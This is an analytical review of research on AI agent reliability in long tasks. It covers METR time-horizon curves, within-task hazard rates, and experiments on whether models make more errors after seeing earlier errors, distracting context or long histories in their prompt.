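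Barry measured those errors in a research note the following month, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). He estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of about four. These errors are large, but they probably don't fully explain what Moss found. Even if every human time in the suite were a guess, they would account for a little under half of the variance that Moss estimates. The comparison is rough because it spans two different statistical models, but it suggests that much of the spread comes from real differences in how hard tasks of equal human length are for AI.

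The relation between human time and difficulty isn't a straight line either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates its shape from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. On average, difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Because an agent's success rate falls little between 2 and 30 minutes while task length grows fifteenfold, its hazard rate per human minute appears to drop sharply, even though its behavior during a run may not have changed.

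This flat stretch matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fall inside it. For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curve nearly coincides with METR's, so the flat stretch does little to explain why κ is also below 1 for them.

Failures on very easy tasks may explain more. Agents occasionally fail trivial tasks that take a few seconds or minutes, and METR's curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter everywhere. To test how much this matters, Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. Although this only improved the model's record, the fitted 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now drop more steeply. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. In survival analysis, a flat curve implies a falling hazard rate, so part of the evidence for a falling rate comes from a few failures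 on tasks too short for errors to accumulate.

Other explanations are possible. A comment under the LessWrong post *A slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing …* suggests that every task may include some difficulty that doesn't grow with its length, such as understanding the instructions, which would make up a larger share of the difficulty of short tasks. Long tasks may also contain more repetition or offer more alternative routes to the goal.

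Barry's comparison of curves is also a reason not to conclude much from any one model's κ. He fitted each curve with some task families left out, then tested how well it predicted the results on those families. The Weibull curve and METR's did about equally well, as in Hamilton's comparison. A version of METR's curve that gave all the AI models the same slope predicted best, which means that fitting a separate slope for each model added more noise than information.

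### One curve, many possible hazards

These analyses make it plausible that task heterogeneity flattens METR's curves, but they don't establish what remains once the flattening is accounted for. Ruiqi Zhao of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, worked out the limits of what a success curve can reveal. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a preprint from November, starts from a simple model of a single task:

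chance of success = exp(−Z × (t / s)^k).

Z is the task's difficulty, and doubling it doubles the hazard rate throughout the task. The *within-task shape* k is the single-task counterpart of κ, which describes the whole curve. The hazard rate rises as the agent works if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. The constant s only sets the unit of time. All tasks have the same k but differ in Z, and the success curve is the average over all values of Z.

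METR's log-logistic curve has a slope β. Zhao shows that for any k of at least β, some distribution of difficulties reproduces the curve exactly, but for any smaller k, none does. The same holds for a Weibull curve, with κ in place of β. Variation in difficulty can flatten a success curve but never steepen it, so the fitted slope is only a lower limit on k.

A model for which Hamilton found κ = 0.6 could therefore have a k of 0.6, 1 or 3, which means its hazard rate could fall, stay constant or rise steeply within each task while the success curve looked the same. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because even a perfectly measured curve would fit all three cases. For example, Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazard rates and varied difficulty, and a Weibull fit to the results gave a κ of 0.53.

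A log-logistic curve leaves all three possibilities open when its slope is at or below 1, which is equivalent to the 80% horizon being at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is right at that limit in Ord's 2025 data, and GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are well below it in METR's February 2026 figures. If the slope is above 1, no mixture of constant hazard rates can produce the curve, and within Zhao's model k must also be above 1.

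Zhao acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Demographers described the same effect in the 1970s. If frail people die young, a group's death rate can fall over the years even though no individual's risk of dying falls. Zhao also credits Ranadhir Ghosh and Pranay Mahendrakar with making the point informally for AI agents, Ghosh in the documentation of a software package and Mahendrakar in his October 2026 preprint *Three hazards under one horizon*. The preprint argues that the constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data. Mahendrakar reckons that the choice of account barely affects the trend in 50% horizons but does affect every forecast of high reliability. He recommends that evaluators run each task repeatedly and report the distribution of success rates across tasks instead of a single curve.

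### Running the same task twice

How often repeated runs of the same task have the same outcome indicates how much tasks vary in difficulty, which the success curve does not show. In the example with hard and easy tasks, the agent completes 52% of forty-minute tasks. If those tasks were all equally difficult, two independent runs of the same task would both succeed 27% of the time (0.52 squared). In the example, both succeed 47.5% of the time, because nearly all the successes come from easy tasks, where another run almost always succeeds too.

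A success curve can also show whether the hazard rate rises or falls during a task. The agent in the example completes 80-minute tasks 47.5% of the time, which is also its chance of succeeding at two 40-minute runs in a row. The two figures match when the hazard rate is constant, because two 40-minute runs then carry the same total risk as one 80-minute run of equal difficulty. If the hazard rate rises as the agent works, the last 40 minutes of the long task are riskier than a fresh start on a short one, so the agent is more likely to succeed at both short runs than at the long one. If the hazard rate falls, the agent is more likely to succeed at the long run.

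Zhao's model makes this exact. Two runs of a task both succeed with probability exp(−2Z × (t / s)^k). That is also the chance of a single success on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. Since it holds for every value of Z, it holds for the average:

chance that both runs succeed at length t = success rate at length 2^(1/k) × t.

The multiplier is 2 when k is 1, and less than 2 when the hazard rate rises. The possibilities below are for an agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope β of 0.8.

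| Within-task shape k | Hazard rate within a task | One run succeeds at 60 minutes | Two runs both succeed at 60 minutes | Length at which one run does as well as those two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falling | 0.50 | 0.33 | 143 minutes |
| 1 | constant | 0.50 | 0.36 | 120 minutes |
| 2 | rising | 0.50 | 0.43 | 85 minutes |

The column for single runs is the same in every row, and the rows would also match at any other task length. The chance of two successes differs by only three percentage points here between a falling hazard rate and a constant one, so Zhao has to combine tasks of all lengths to estimate k. If the agent always succeeded on half the tasks and never on the other half, the chance of two successes would reach its maximum of 0.50, and k would be infinite.

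When an AI model attempts one of METR's tasks several times, the runs usually all succeed or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian looked at every set of runs by one model on one task and found this in 83% of them. The figure would be about 60% if a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes humans. GPT-5's mostly all-or-nothing results on tasks of roughly two hours show the same pattern.

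Agents appear to take different routes to the same success or failure, so this agreement doesn't come from simple repetition. Researchers at Princeton who study agent reliability find that, from one run to the next, an agent picks similar types of action but carries them out in a different order and uses very different amounts of text and computation.

### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied the test to METR's two public sets of results, Time Horizon 1.0 (170 tasks) and the newer Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks), and estimated 1/k for each AI model. An estimate below 1 suggests that the hazard rate rises, and an estimate above 1 suggests that it falls.

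No model's 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 1 in either release. Zhao repeated the analysis with variations such as dropping the shortest tasks or changing the weights, and still found no such interval in more than 600 combinations of model and method. These combinations reuse the same runs, so they amount to far fewer than 600 independent tests. Zhao describes the result as a failure to detect falling hazard rates, which is weaker than evidence that they don't fall. Still, the repeated runs give no support to Hamilton and Ord's reading of the curve.

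For leading models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the estimates instead suggest that the hazard rate rises. However, runs that METR launched together could have similar outcomes because of a shared temporary fault, such as a slow server, which would make the hazard rate appear to rise. Zhao therefore also compared only runs from separate batches, which started at least an hour apart.

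| Release | Model | Estimate of 1/k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | o4-mini | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.76 |
| Older | o3 | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.76 |
| Older | GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.54 |
| Older | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.79 |
| Older | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.61 |
| Newer | Claude 4 Opus | 0.67 | 0.37 to 1.19 |
| Newer | o3 | 0.46 | 0.21 to 0.88 |
| Newer | GPT-5 | 0.45 | 0.23 to 0.82 |
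| Newer | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.97 |
| Newer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.05 |

All five intervals in the older release are below 1, as are three of the five in the newer release, where only five of the ten leading models had enough tasks with runs in separate batches. The estimate for GPT-5 in the older release means that two successes on one-hour tasks are as likely as a single success on a task of about 74 minutes. With a constant hazard rate, they would be only as likely as a single success on a two-hour task.

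The two releases share 155 tasks and some of the runs, so neither independently confirms the other. Zhao also didn't correct the intervals for the number of models tested. A separate preprint by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, provides similar evidence using sets of four runs. On average across models, the horizon at which all four runs succeed is about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, depending on the release. A constant hazard rate would make it four times shorter. But Merlet Echavarría also used METR's runs, and interpreted the gap as a measure of reliability without drawing conclusions about hazard rates.

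The finding is much less secure when the tasks are separated by how their human times were obtained. Nine of the ten leading models in the newer release have intervals below 1 across all pairs of runs and all tasks, but none does on only the tasks that people were timed completing. Zhao could test six models on only the tasks with estimated times, and none of those has an interval below 1 either.

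Smaller sets of tasks produce wider intervals, which could be part of the reason, but the estimates also change. Across all eligible models in the newer release, not just the leading ones, the median of 1/k is 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for tasks with measured times and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times. The median for all tasks is lower than for either group alone. The three medians cover slightly different sets of models, so the pattern may mean little, but it is what one would expect if combining the two groups created some of the apparent rise. Zhao names the changing composition of the suite and error in the human times as possible causes, and doesn't settle on either.

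### What the test has to assume

The estimates depend on three assumptions that METR's data can't confirm.

The analysis requires runs of the same task to be independent, apart from sharing the task's difficulty. Zhao found no sign that runs in the same batch agree more often than runs in separate batches, but the check is weak. In simulations with a modest excess correlation of 0.1, it detected the correlation only 5 to 13% of the time. Restricting the analysis to separate batches also doesn't remove influences that persist from one batch to the next. But a correlation of 0.1 would be too small to overturn the result. Raising a leading model's estimate to 1 would take a correlation of at least 0.26 in the newer release and 0.57 in the older one.

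The mix of difficulties must also be the same at every length. This condition is hard to meet for METR's suite because its short and long tasks come largely from different collections. Zhao gives an artificial example in which the true 1/k is 0.5 and a changing mix of tasks moves the estimate to 0.70 or 0.32, depending on how the mix changes. Leaving out METR's own collection of very short tasks makes little difference to the count of intervals below 1, which is reassuring but addresses only one source of change in the mix.

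Finally, k describes how risk changes during a task only if the first hour of a four-hour task carries the same risk as a one-hour task of the same difficulty. Otherwise, k describes differences between tasks. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so its data provide no evidence on whether this condition holds.

The last two assumptions could fail together. For example, an agent might complete every run of a task if it has the knowledge the task requires, and no run if it doesn't. Longer tasks might more often require something it doesn't know, so that it can do 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks. Two runs of the same task would then always have the same outcome, and Zhao's formula would give an infinite k, as though the hazard rate rose without limit. But no run would get riskier as it went on, because whether the agent would fail was settled before the run began.

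Zhao grants that METR's data fit this kind of reading. A k above 1 may mean only that, across tasks, difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a human needs. The high agreement between runs fits this reading well, as does Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty stays flat over a long range of task lengths and then rises beyond 30 minutes.

Error in the human times has the opposite effect, at least if the recorded times scatter randomly around the true times. It makes 1/k look too large, which hides a rising hazard rate. Using Barry's estimates of the error, Zhao calculated that correcting for it would lower the median 1/k of leading models from 0.52 to 0.43 in the newer release. This correction is too large if the true times instead scatter around the recorded ones.

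Even a hazard rate that truly rises within tasks would not prove self-conditioning. An agent with a constant 1% error rate per step, on a task that fails at the third error, has a 1.4% chance of failing in the first 50 steps. If it gets through those, it has a 6.6% chance of failing in the next 50, because by then it has often made one or two errors already. Its risk of failing the task rises nearly fivefold even though its error rate stays the same. Someone who has only pass-or-fail scores can't tell this agent from one that makes more errors as it goes.

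Some of Zhao's conclusions are better supported than others. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, with the author checking the results. The claim that a success curve can't rule out a rising hazard rate rests on established theorems, and the formula for two runs can be verified by hand in a line or two. Those parts are solid, and they are enough to undermine the inference that agents with κ below 1 get safer as they work. The claim that hazard rates rise for leading models depends on the three assumptions and on many choices about METR's data, and I would call it suggestive at most.

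### An experiment that could decide

The missing data are success rates on the same task at several lengths. Zhao proposes collecting them by having the agent start a task from the beginning many times and stopping it at different points. For example, a task might have eight stages with a check after each, and runs could end after stage two, four or eight. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time at two stages, a constant hazard rate predicts 81% at four and 66% at eight. Lower success rates would mean that the risk rises during the task, and higher rates would mean that it falls. Because the comparison uses only one task, it can't be distorted by hard tasks dropping out.

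The experiment would need many runs. With 50 runs at each length, the standard error on a success rate of 81% is about 5.5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 81% from 75%. A convincing answer would need to combine results from many such tasks, and suitable tasks would be harder to build because METR prefers tasks that don't split into independent pieces.

Later stages might also be harder than earlier ones. To check, an experimenter could start some runs at stage five, giving the agent correct work from the first four stages and a short history. The experimenter would then compare how often these runs fail in stages five to eight with how often runs that began at stage one and reached stage five with correct work do. If the rates are the same, the difficulty of the later stages explains the higher risk. If the runs started at stage five fail less often, something about having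 done the earlier work raises the risk.

The experimenter could then test for self-conditioning by planting wrong steps in some of the agent's histories while keeping their length and the working files the same. In further runs, the experimenter would also plant the error in the files and count how often the agent finds and repairs it before the end.

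## Do models make more errors after seeing their own errors?

Sinha and colleagues ran a simple form of this experiment in 2025, without working files. They chose a task in which every step is easy, wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, and measured how its accuracy on a later step changed with the share of those answers that were wrong. Their paper, revised for ICLR 2026, is still the main evidence for self-conditioning.

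### Keeping a running sum

The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with integers between −99 and 99, along with a few worked examples. Each turn names a word. The model looks up the word's value, adds it to the running sum and replies with the new sum, without writing out any reasoning. If "coach" is −31 and "alarm" is 88, the sum after those two words is 57. The model never has to decide what to do next or recall a fact from its training, so its errors can't come from poor planning or missing knowledge.

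Models can do the parts of this task separately. In tests without a running sum, they looked up values and added pairs of integers almost perfectly, even over long runs. When Sinha and colleagues supplied the numbers directly and the models only had to keep the sum, accuracy fell slowly. Models did worse when they had to look up values and keep the sum at the same time.

All the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models except the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Self-conditioning can't explain that fall. Task accuracy counts only runs with no errors so far, so it would be the same with or without self-conditioning, as it was for the two agents in the earlier 100-step example.

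Ordinary compounding could explain the drop in task accuracy. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn brings task accuracy down to 50% by turn 15. A model could make errors at this rate on later turns and still almost never fail the first, which is easier because the sum starts at zero and the right answer is just the value of the first word. Some of the errors were failures to follow the answer format. These affected around a tenth of samples overall and more for Qwen3-8B, which tended to write out the addition instead of giving only the result.

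### Rewriting the history

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. Self-conditioning could be the cause, since turn accuracy includes turns that come after an error, but the growing length of the history could also be the cause.

To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They set the share of wrong answers, kept the number of turns the same, and scored the model's answer at turn 100.

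Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at turn 1 even when all the earlier answers were right. Sinha and colleagues attribute this gap to long-context degradation, though part of it may arise because the first turn is easy. Accuracy at turn 100 dropped further with each increase in the share of wrong earlier answers, as self-conditioning predicts.

The most convincing results come from three very large models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all answering without reasoning. When the history contained no errors, they were close to perfect at turn 100, so the length of the context alone barely reduced their accuracy. All three still became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose, and long-context degradation can't explain much of that loss.

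Among the smaller models, greater size improved accuracy on clean histories but did not remove the effect of errors. The paper also claims at one point that scaling increases self-conditioning. That is harder to support, because a model that is nearly perfect on a clean history can lose more accuracy than one that already fails often.

Sinha and colleagues propose that in-context learning causes models to make more errors after seeing their own. This would explain why making models larger doesn't help, since larger models are better at continuing patterns. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it directly. A direct test might show models wrong answers that follow a rule, such as always being 10 too high, and compare the effect with that of wrong answers that follow no rule. If models are continuing a pattern, their new answers should follow the rule too.

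### What thinking changes

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter what share of the earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting tasks right, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever text it has. Alternatively, earlier turns may have less influence on a thinking model because the software removes its old reasoning from the history before each new turn.

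In a third case from the same paper, Sinha and colleagues prompted Gemma3 models to reason step by step (*chain-of-thought* prompting). The models stopped reasoning altogether if the history left out earlier reasoning, so it had to stay in. The researchers generated this earlier reasoning with a program, errors included, and the models did self-condition.

| | Reasons before answering | Old reasoning in the history | Errors in the history lower accuracy |
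|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking off | No | None to keep | Yes |
| Qwen3, thinking on | Yes | Removed | No |
| Gemma3, chain of thought | Yes | Kept, with planted errors | Yes |

We can infer more from the two Qwen3 rows than the paper does. The rows differ only in the reasoning that the model writes at turn 100. Both use the same weights, because one Qwen3 model can run with thinking on or off, and in both the model reads a history of bare answers. Removing old reasoning therefore can't explain the difference in results, and training can explain it only through what it taught the model to do while thinking.

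In the Gemma3 row, the model had faulty reasoning in its history and lacked Qwen3's training to think. Either could explain why reasoning didn't help. Separating the two explanations would require running a thinking model with its faulty reasoning left in the history.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) comes close to that test. Its agents move and delete files, some of which are locked, while background events switch the locks. The agent learns which lock has changed but not whether it is now open, so it has to work that out from the history. With Qwen3-8B, 22.8% of attempted moves and deletions violated a lock when the model acted directly. When it reasoned first, the rate was 1.4% to 2.3%, whether or not its old reasoning stayed in the history. In longer episodes of sixteen turns, keeping the old reasoning cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

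So a thinking model can do well while keeping its old reasoning. But these agents made few errors, and most of the reasoning they kept was presumably sound. In another test, Mouseli and Moayedi looked at notes that were right when the agent wrote them but became wrong when a lock changed. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved a newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases if it could read its old note, compared with 10 of 75 if it couldn't. With both fresh reasoning and the note, it moved the file in 21 of 75. Confusion about the order of events probably explains some of these errors, since numbering the events halved the errors when the researchers repeated the test.

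Reinforcement learning alone looks like a weak remedy, at least for small models. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers to a multiple-choice question in the history and then asked the question again. With three earlier wrong answers, Qwen3-4B averaged 46% on tests of social reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers raised this only to 47%, while training with wrong answers in the context raised it to 65%. Neither kind of training helped this model on logical reasoning, although both helped one of the other models. None of them were thinking models, and their training was far shorter than the training that produces a thinking model, so the result doesn't rule out the first explanation.

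### How a thinking model might get round the errors

Sinha and colleagues read the Qwen3 models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. That is odd for a running sum, because computing the sum at turn 100 requires either the sum from turn 99 or the values of all hundred words.

Thinking lets a model add all the values again from the start. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six values in one turn, while the thinking model DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. A model that starts again from the words doesn't need its old answers, so errors in them do no harm. This workaround would be possible only because the history still contains every input. An agent that has spent an hour changing files, however, usually can't work out their current state from its instructions.

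It isn't certain that the Qwen3 models worked out the sum afresh each time. The paper defines a turn as accurate if the answer equals the previous total plus the new value, even when the previous total is wrong. After an error, a model that correctly worked out the sum afresh would give the true total and be marked wrong. If the scoring followed this definition strictly, the models must have used their last answer to be marked correct after an error, even though they didn't mention it as a past answer.

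Thinking protects models much less when the errors concern the problem they are trying to solve. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. The table shows the share of correct answers on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts per problem.

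| Model | No failed solution | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7% | 20.2% | 11.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

Cheng and colleagues chose problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so the drops would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of problems. Still, the two Qwen3 models lost much of their accuracy while thinking. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only a few points, and nothing on some other sets of problems.

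A failed solution to the same problem can mislead a model in a way that an old running sum can't, because it gives the model a line of reasoning to follow. Cheng and colleagues measured this with the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. When models were shown a failed solution, the trees of their new solutions were closer to the failed one than when they started from scratch. Sinha and colleagues' claim that "thinking fixes self-conditioning" therefore fits Qwen3 on the running sum but is too strong as a general rule.

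### Shorter histories, corrected histories and self-checks

If seeing old errors causes new ones, removing them from the model's context should help. Sinha and colleagues let Gemma3-12B see only its most recent turns while it kept a running sum, and it sustained the task for longer as they reduced the number of turns it could see. Some of the gain may come from the shorter history alone. The method suits a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past, but few agent tasks have this property.

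Asking the model to check itself worked less well. Each turn's prompt included an instruction to verify the last answer and, if necessary, add up the whole history again. The Gemma3 models, using chain of thought, did better in the early turns, but the checks were so long that the models filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and they often made mistakes in the check itself.

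Cheng and colleagues warned models that an earlier solution was wrong, but most still did much worse than with no earlier solution. Having the model filter the failed solution, keeping only the steps it judged useful, helped more. On a set of hard science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 48% with no failed solution, 27% with one, and 45% after filtering. It scored 25% when asked to revise the failed solution instead. Filtering and revising each at least double the amount of computation.

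Correcting the errors in an agent's history can also make the history inaccurate. This doesn't happen in the running-sum task, where the history is the only record of the sum. But if an agent has saved a wrong value to a database, editing the history doesn't change the database, so the two no longer match.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this with two recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They stopped 319 agent runs after the agent saved a wrong value, then let one of the two models take over from that point. The score was the share of the next few outstanding items that ended up correct.

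The models got 50% of these items right when the history was unchanged, and 44% when it falsely showed that the agent had saved the correct value. Adding a note identifying the mistake and giving the correct value raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length without this information.

This doesn't contradict self-conditioning, because the score depends on both repairing the old error and avoiding new ones. The wrong item counted toward the score in 272 of the 319 runs, and an agent has little reason to revisit an item its history shows as finished. A cleaner history might have made new errors less likely and still lowered the score. For anyone who manages an agent's history, though, the lower score is what matters, and deleting an error from the history is safe only once someone has also repaired its effects.

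### Are planted errors like real ones?

When a model has just read 99 wrong sums, they conflict with the instructions and worked examples, which ask for a running sum. The model might infer that the task has changed, or that any number is acceptable. This explanation is largely compatible with the in-context learning account, in which the model also infers what comes next from the examples it has. Because of this possible confusion about the task, results from wholly wrong histories may not carry over to normal runs, in which most earlier answers are right.

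In a normal run, the size of the effect depends on how much a few errors raise the error rate. Suppose a model's error rate is 2% after a history with no errors and rises linearly with the share of wrong answers, reaching 52% when all of them are wrong. If only the model's own errors enter the history, its error rate at turn 100 averages about 4%. If the rate after an all-wrong history were 92%, the average at turn 100 would be about 9%. Planted errors can therefore raise the error rate sharply even when it rises only modestly in a normal run. The rise in a normal run would be larger if the first few errors caused most of the increase.

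Evidence from other tasks suggests that the first error often makes later errors more likely. In Nam and colleagues' tests of three small open models, one earlier wrong answer lowered accuracy by 10% to 42%, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%.

Planted errors may also differ in kind from natural ones. Sinha and colleagues describe theirs only as artificial outputs in the right format, and a model's own errors may look different, such as a single wrong digit. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) suggests that the difference could matter. The study trained models to correct errors inserted into their reasoning. The models learned to correct inserted errors reliably but not the errors they made themselves, even though the inserted ones covered the same overall range.

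That result is about whether models correct errors, so it doesn't tell us whether natural errors would cause more self-conditioning or less. But an error doesn't have to be plausible to do harm. Nam and colleagues picked wrong options at random, and after ten repetitions of one, it made up between 75% and 99% of the open models' wrong answers.

It is also unclear how much it matters whether the errors are the model's own. Sinha and colleagues presented the wrong answers in their histories as the model's own, but the model hadn't written them. In Nam and colleagues' mathematics test, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost an average of 37% of their accuracy when the wrong answer appeared as their own and 39% when it came from the user.

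Whether a model points out an error depends partly on who appears to have made it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) gave models identical wrong claims under different labels. The models rarely rejected a claim openly when it appeared as their own thought, but often did when it appeared to come from a user or a tool. The study counted only open corrections, and models often worked out the right answer without comment, so the label had little effect on their final answers.

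### Repeated answers, carried values and new errors

Several of these experiments measure a different effect from the one in the running-sum task. When a question is repeated, as in Nam and colleagues' tests, a model can go wrong by copying its last answer. In the running sum, each turn adds a new value, so an old answer is almost never correct, and a rising error rate means that the model is making new errors.

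A model can also carry an earlier error forward without making new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, process a long list of records and number each one in turn. Partway through, Serval changed one number in the history to be 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the numbering was still 10 too high about twenty steps later. The model was adding 1 correctly each time, so those steps would count as correct under turn accuracy. When each new message included the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it, usually within one step.

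Serval also let the model's own answers build up in its history over 400 steps, without planting anything in it. Each record required a small addition and some copying, and the error rate on this part was 0.4% to 0.5% per step throughout. The rate after step 200 was about 1.3 times the earlier rate (95% interval 0.82 to 2.3), so it may not have risen. But at this rate a model makes only one or two such errors in 400 steps, so its history would have contained very few errors that could lead to more.

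### Tests on histories the models wrote themselves

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used natural histories with more errors. They gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, instructions in pieces over several turns. In this setting, models often answer before they have all the information. The researchers then replayed each conversation with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

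Replacing the original replies raised scores by an average of 2.7 points out of 100 across 2,973 conversations. In a smaller set, short replacements raised scores by 6.9 points and replacements as long as the originals raised them by 6.8, so the gain didn't come from shortening the text.

This is evidence that models' own replies can hurt their later answers even when no errors are planted in them. The average effect is small, but the replacement removed good replies as well as bad ones. A wrong early guess might do considerable harm while a useful intermediate result helps, and the two effects would partly cancel out in the average.

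Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received all the instructions at once, and replaced one of its replies at a time. Most replacements made no difference, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved the final score. Some of these improvements may be luck, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and used only conversations that had gone badly. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* similarly reports, from a separate analysis of conversations, that reasoning errors and invented facts sometimes spread from one reply to the next. It proposes selectively leaving out a model's earlier replies.

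Errors that an agent has already repaired may have the opposite effect. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined runs in which an agent recovered from one error and later made another. The agent also recovered from the later error in 76% of cases when both errors were the same type, and in 47.5% when they were different types. The agents may have been continuing a pattern of noticing and fixing mistakes. Or some types of error may be easy to fix, in which case an agent that recovers from one error of that type will tend to recover from the next, whether or not the first is in its history.

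## What else makes errors more frequent in long tasks?

Sinha and colleagues edited a model's history to change only the share of wrong answers. In an ordinary run, other things change too. By step 200, an agent has a much longer history than at step 10, more of it is irrelevant, and the facts it needs may be further back. The agent may also still be using a number it got wrong at step 50. Any of these can make late steps fail more often than early ones, even if seeing old errors has no effect on the model.

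### Length without errors

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length by itself in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the facts for a problem at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of blank space between them, and accuracy fell. They then masked the blank space, so that the model processed only the facts and the question, with a larger distance between them. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy still fell from 97% to 47% at adding three numbers from a list, and from 86.1% to 66.5% on school mathematics.

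The larger commercial models of the time were sturdier. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the school mathematics and Gemini 2.0 gained 6. (The paper's figures for Claude are hard to trust, because they are identical for two unrelated tasks.)

Newer models do better still, at least on average. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before benchmark questions and turned reasoning off where they could. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on each of four benchmarks, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on one of them. These averages combine gains on some questions with losses on others. On the 10% of questions where accuracy fell most, GPT-5.5 lost 4 to 12 points, depending on the benchmark, and Mistral Large 3 lost up to 53.

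The effect of error compounding depends mainly on the average error rate across steps. An agent with a 1% error rate at each of 100 steps has a 36.6% chance of finishing without an error. If irrelevant text eliminated errors at half the steps and doubled the error rate at the other half, the chance would be 36.4%. Changes in risk that cancel out affect which steps fail, which matters if one of them is irreversible, but they hardly affect how often a run fails. On this evidence, 10,000 tokens of meaningless text would not make GPT-5.5's late steps much riskier, but many agent runs are much longer than that.

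A longer context can also make thinking models reason less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put passages of Shakespeare in front of olympiad mathematics problems. All five models reasoned for less time and solved fewer problems.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
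| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |

Much of the lost reasoning was checking. Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained no irrelevant text, and 46% of the time when it contained 16,000 tokens of it. The word "wait" also appeared half as often with the irrelevant text. The reasoning before the removed tokens was identical, so the irrelevant text must have caused the difference.

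Thinking protected the Qwen3 models from the effect of errors in their history. If a long history cuts thinking short, that protection may weaken late in a run, and a thinking model could make more errors just because the history is long. Shorter thinking can have only a slight effect on accuracy, though. Gemini 3 Flash used 74% fewer reasoning tokens on hard science questions when they followed a single unrelated question, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

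### Distracting text

Some kinds of irrelevant text reduce accuracy more than blank space does. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) kept the prompt at 128,000 tokens and varied the share of hard distractors, which are passages that are easy to confuse with useful ones. In three open models, accuracy fell steeply as the share rose to 10% and changed little after that.

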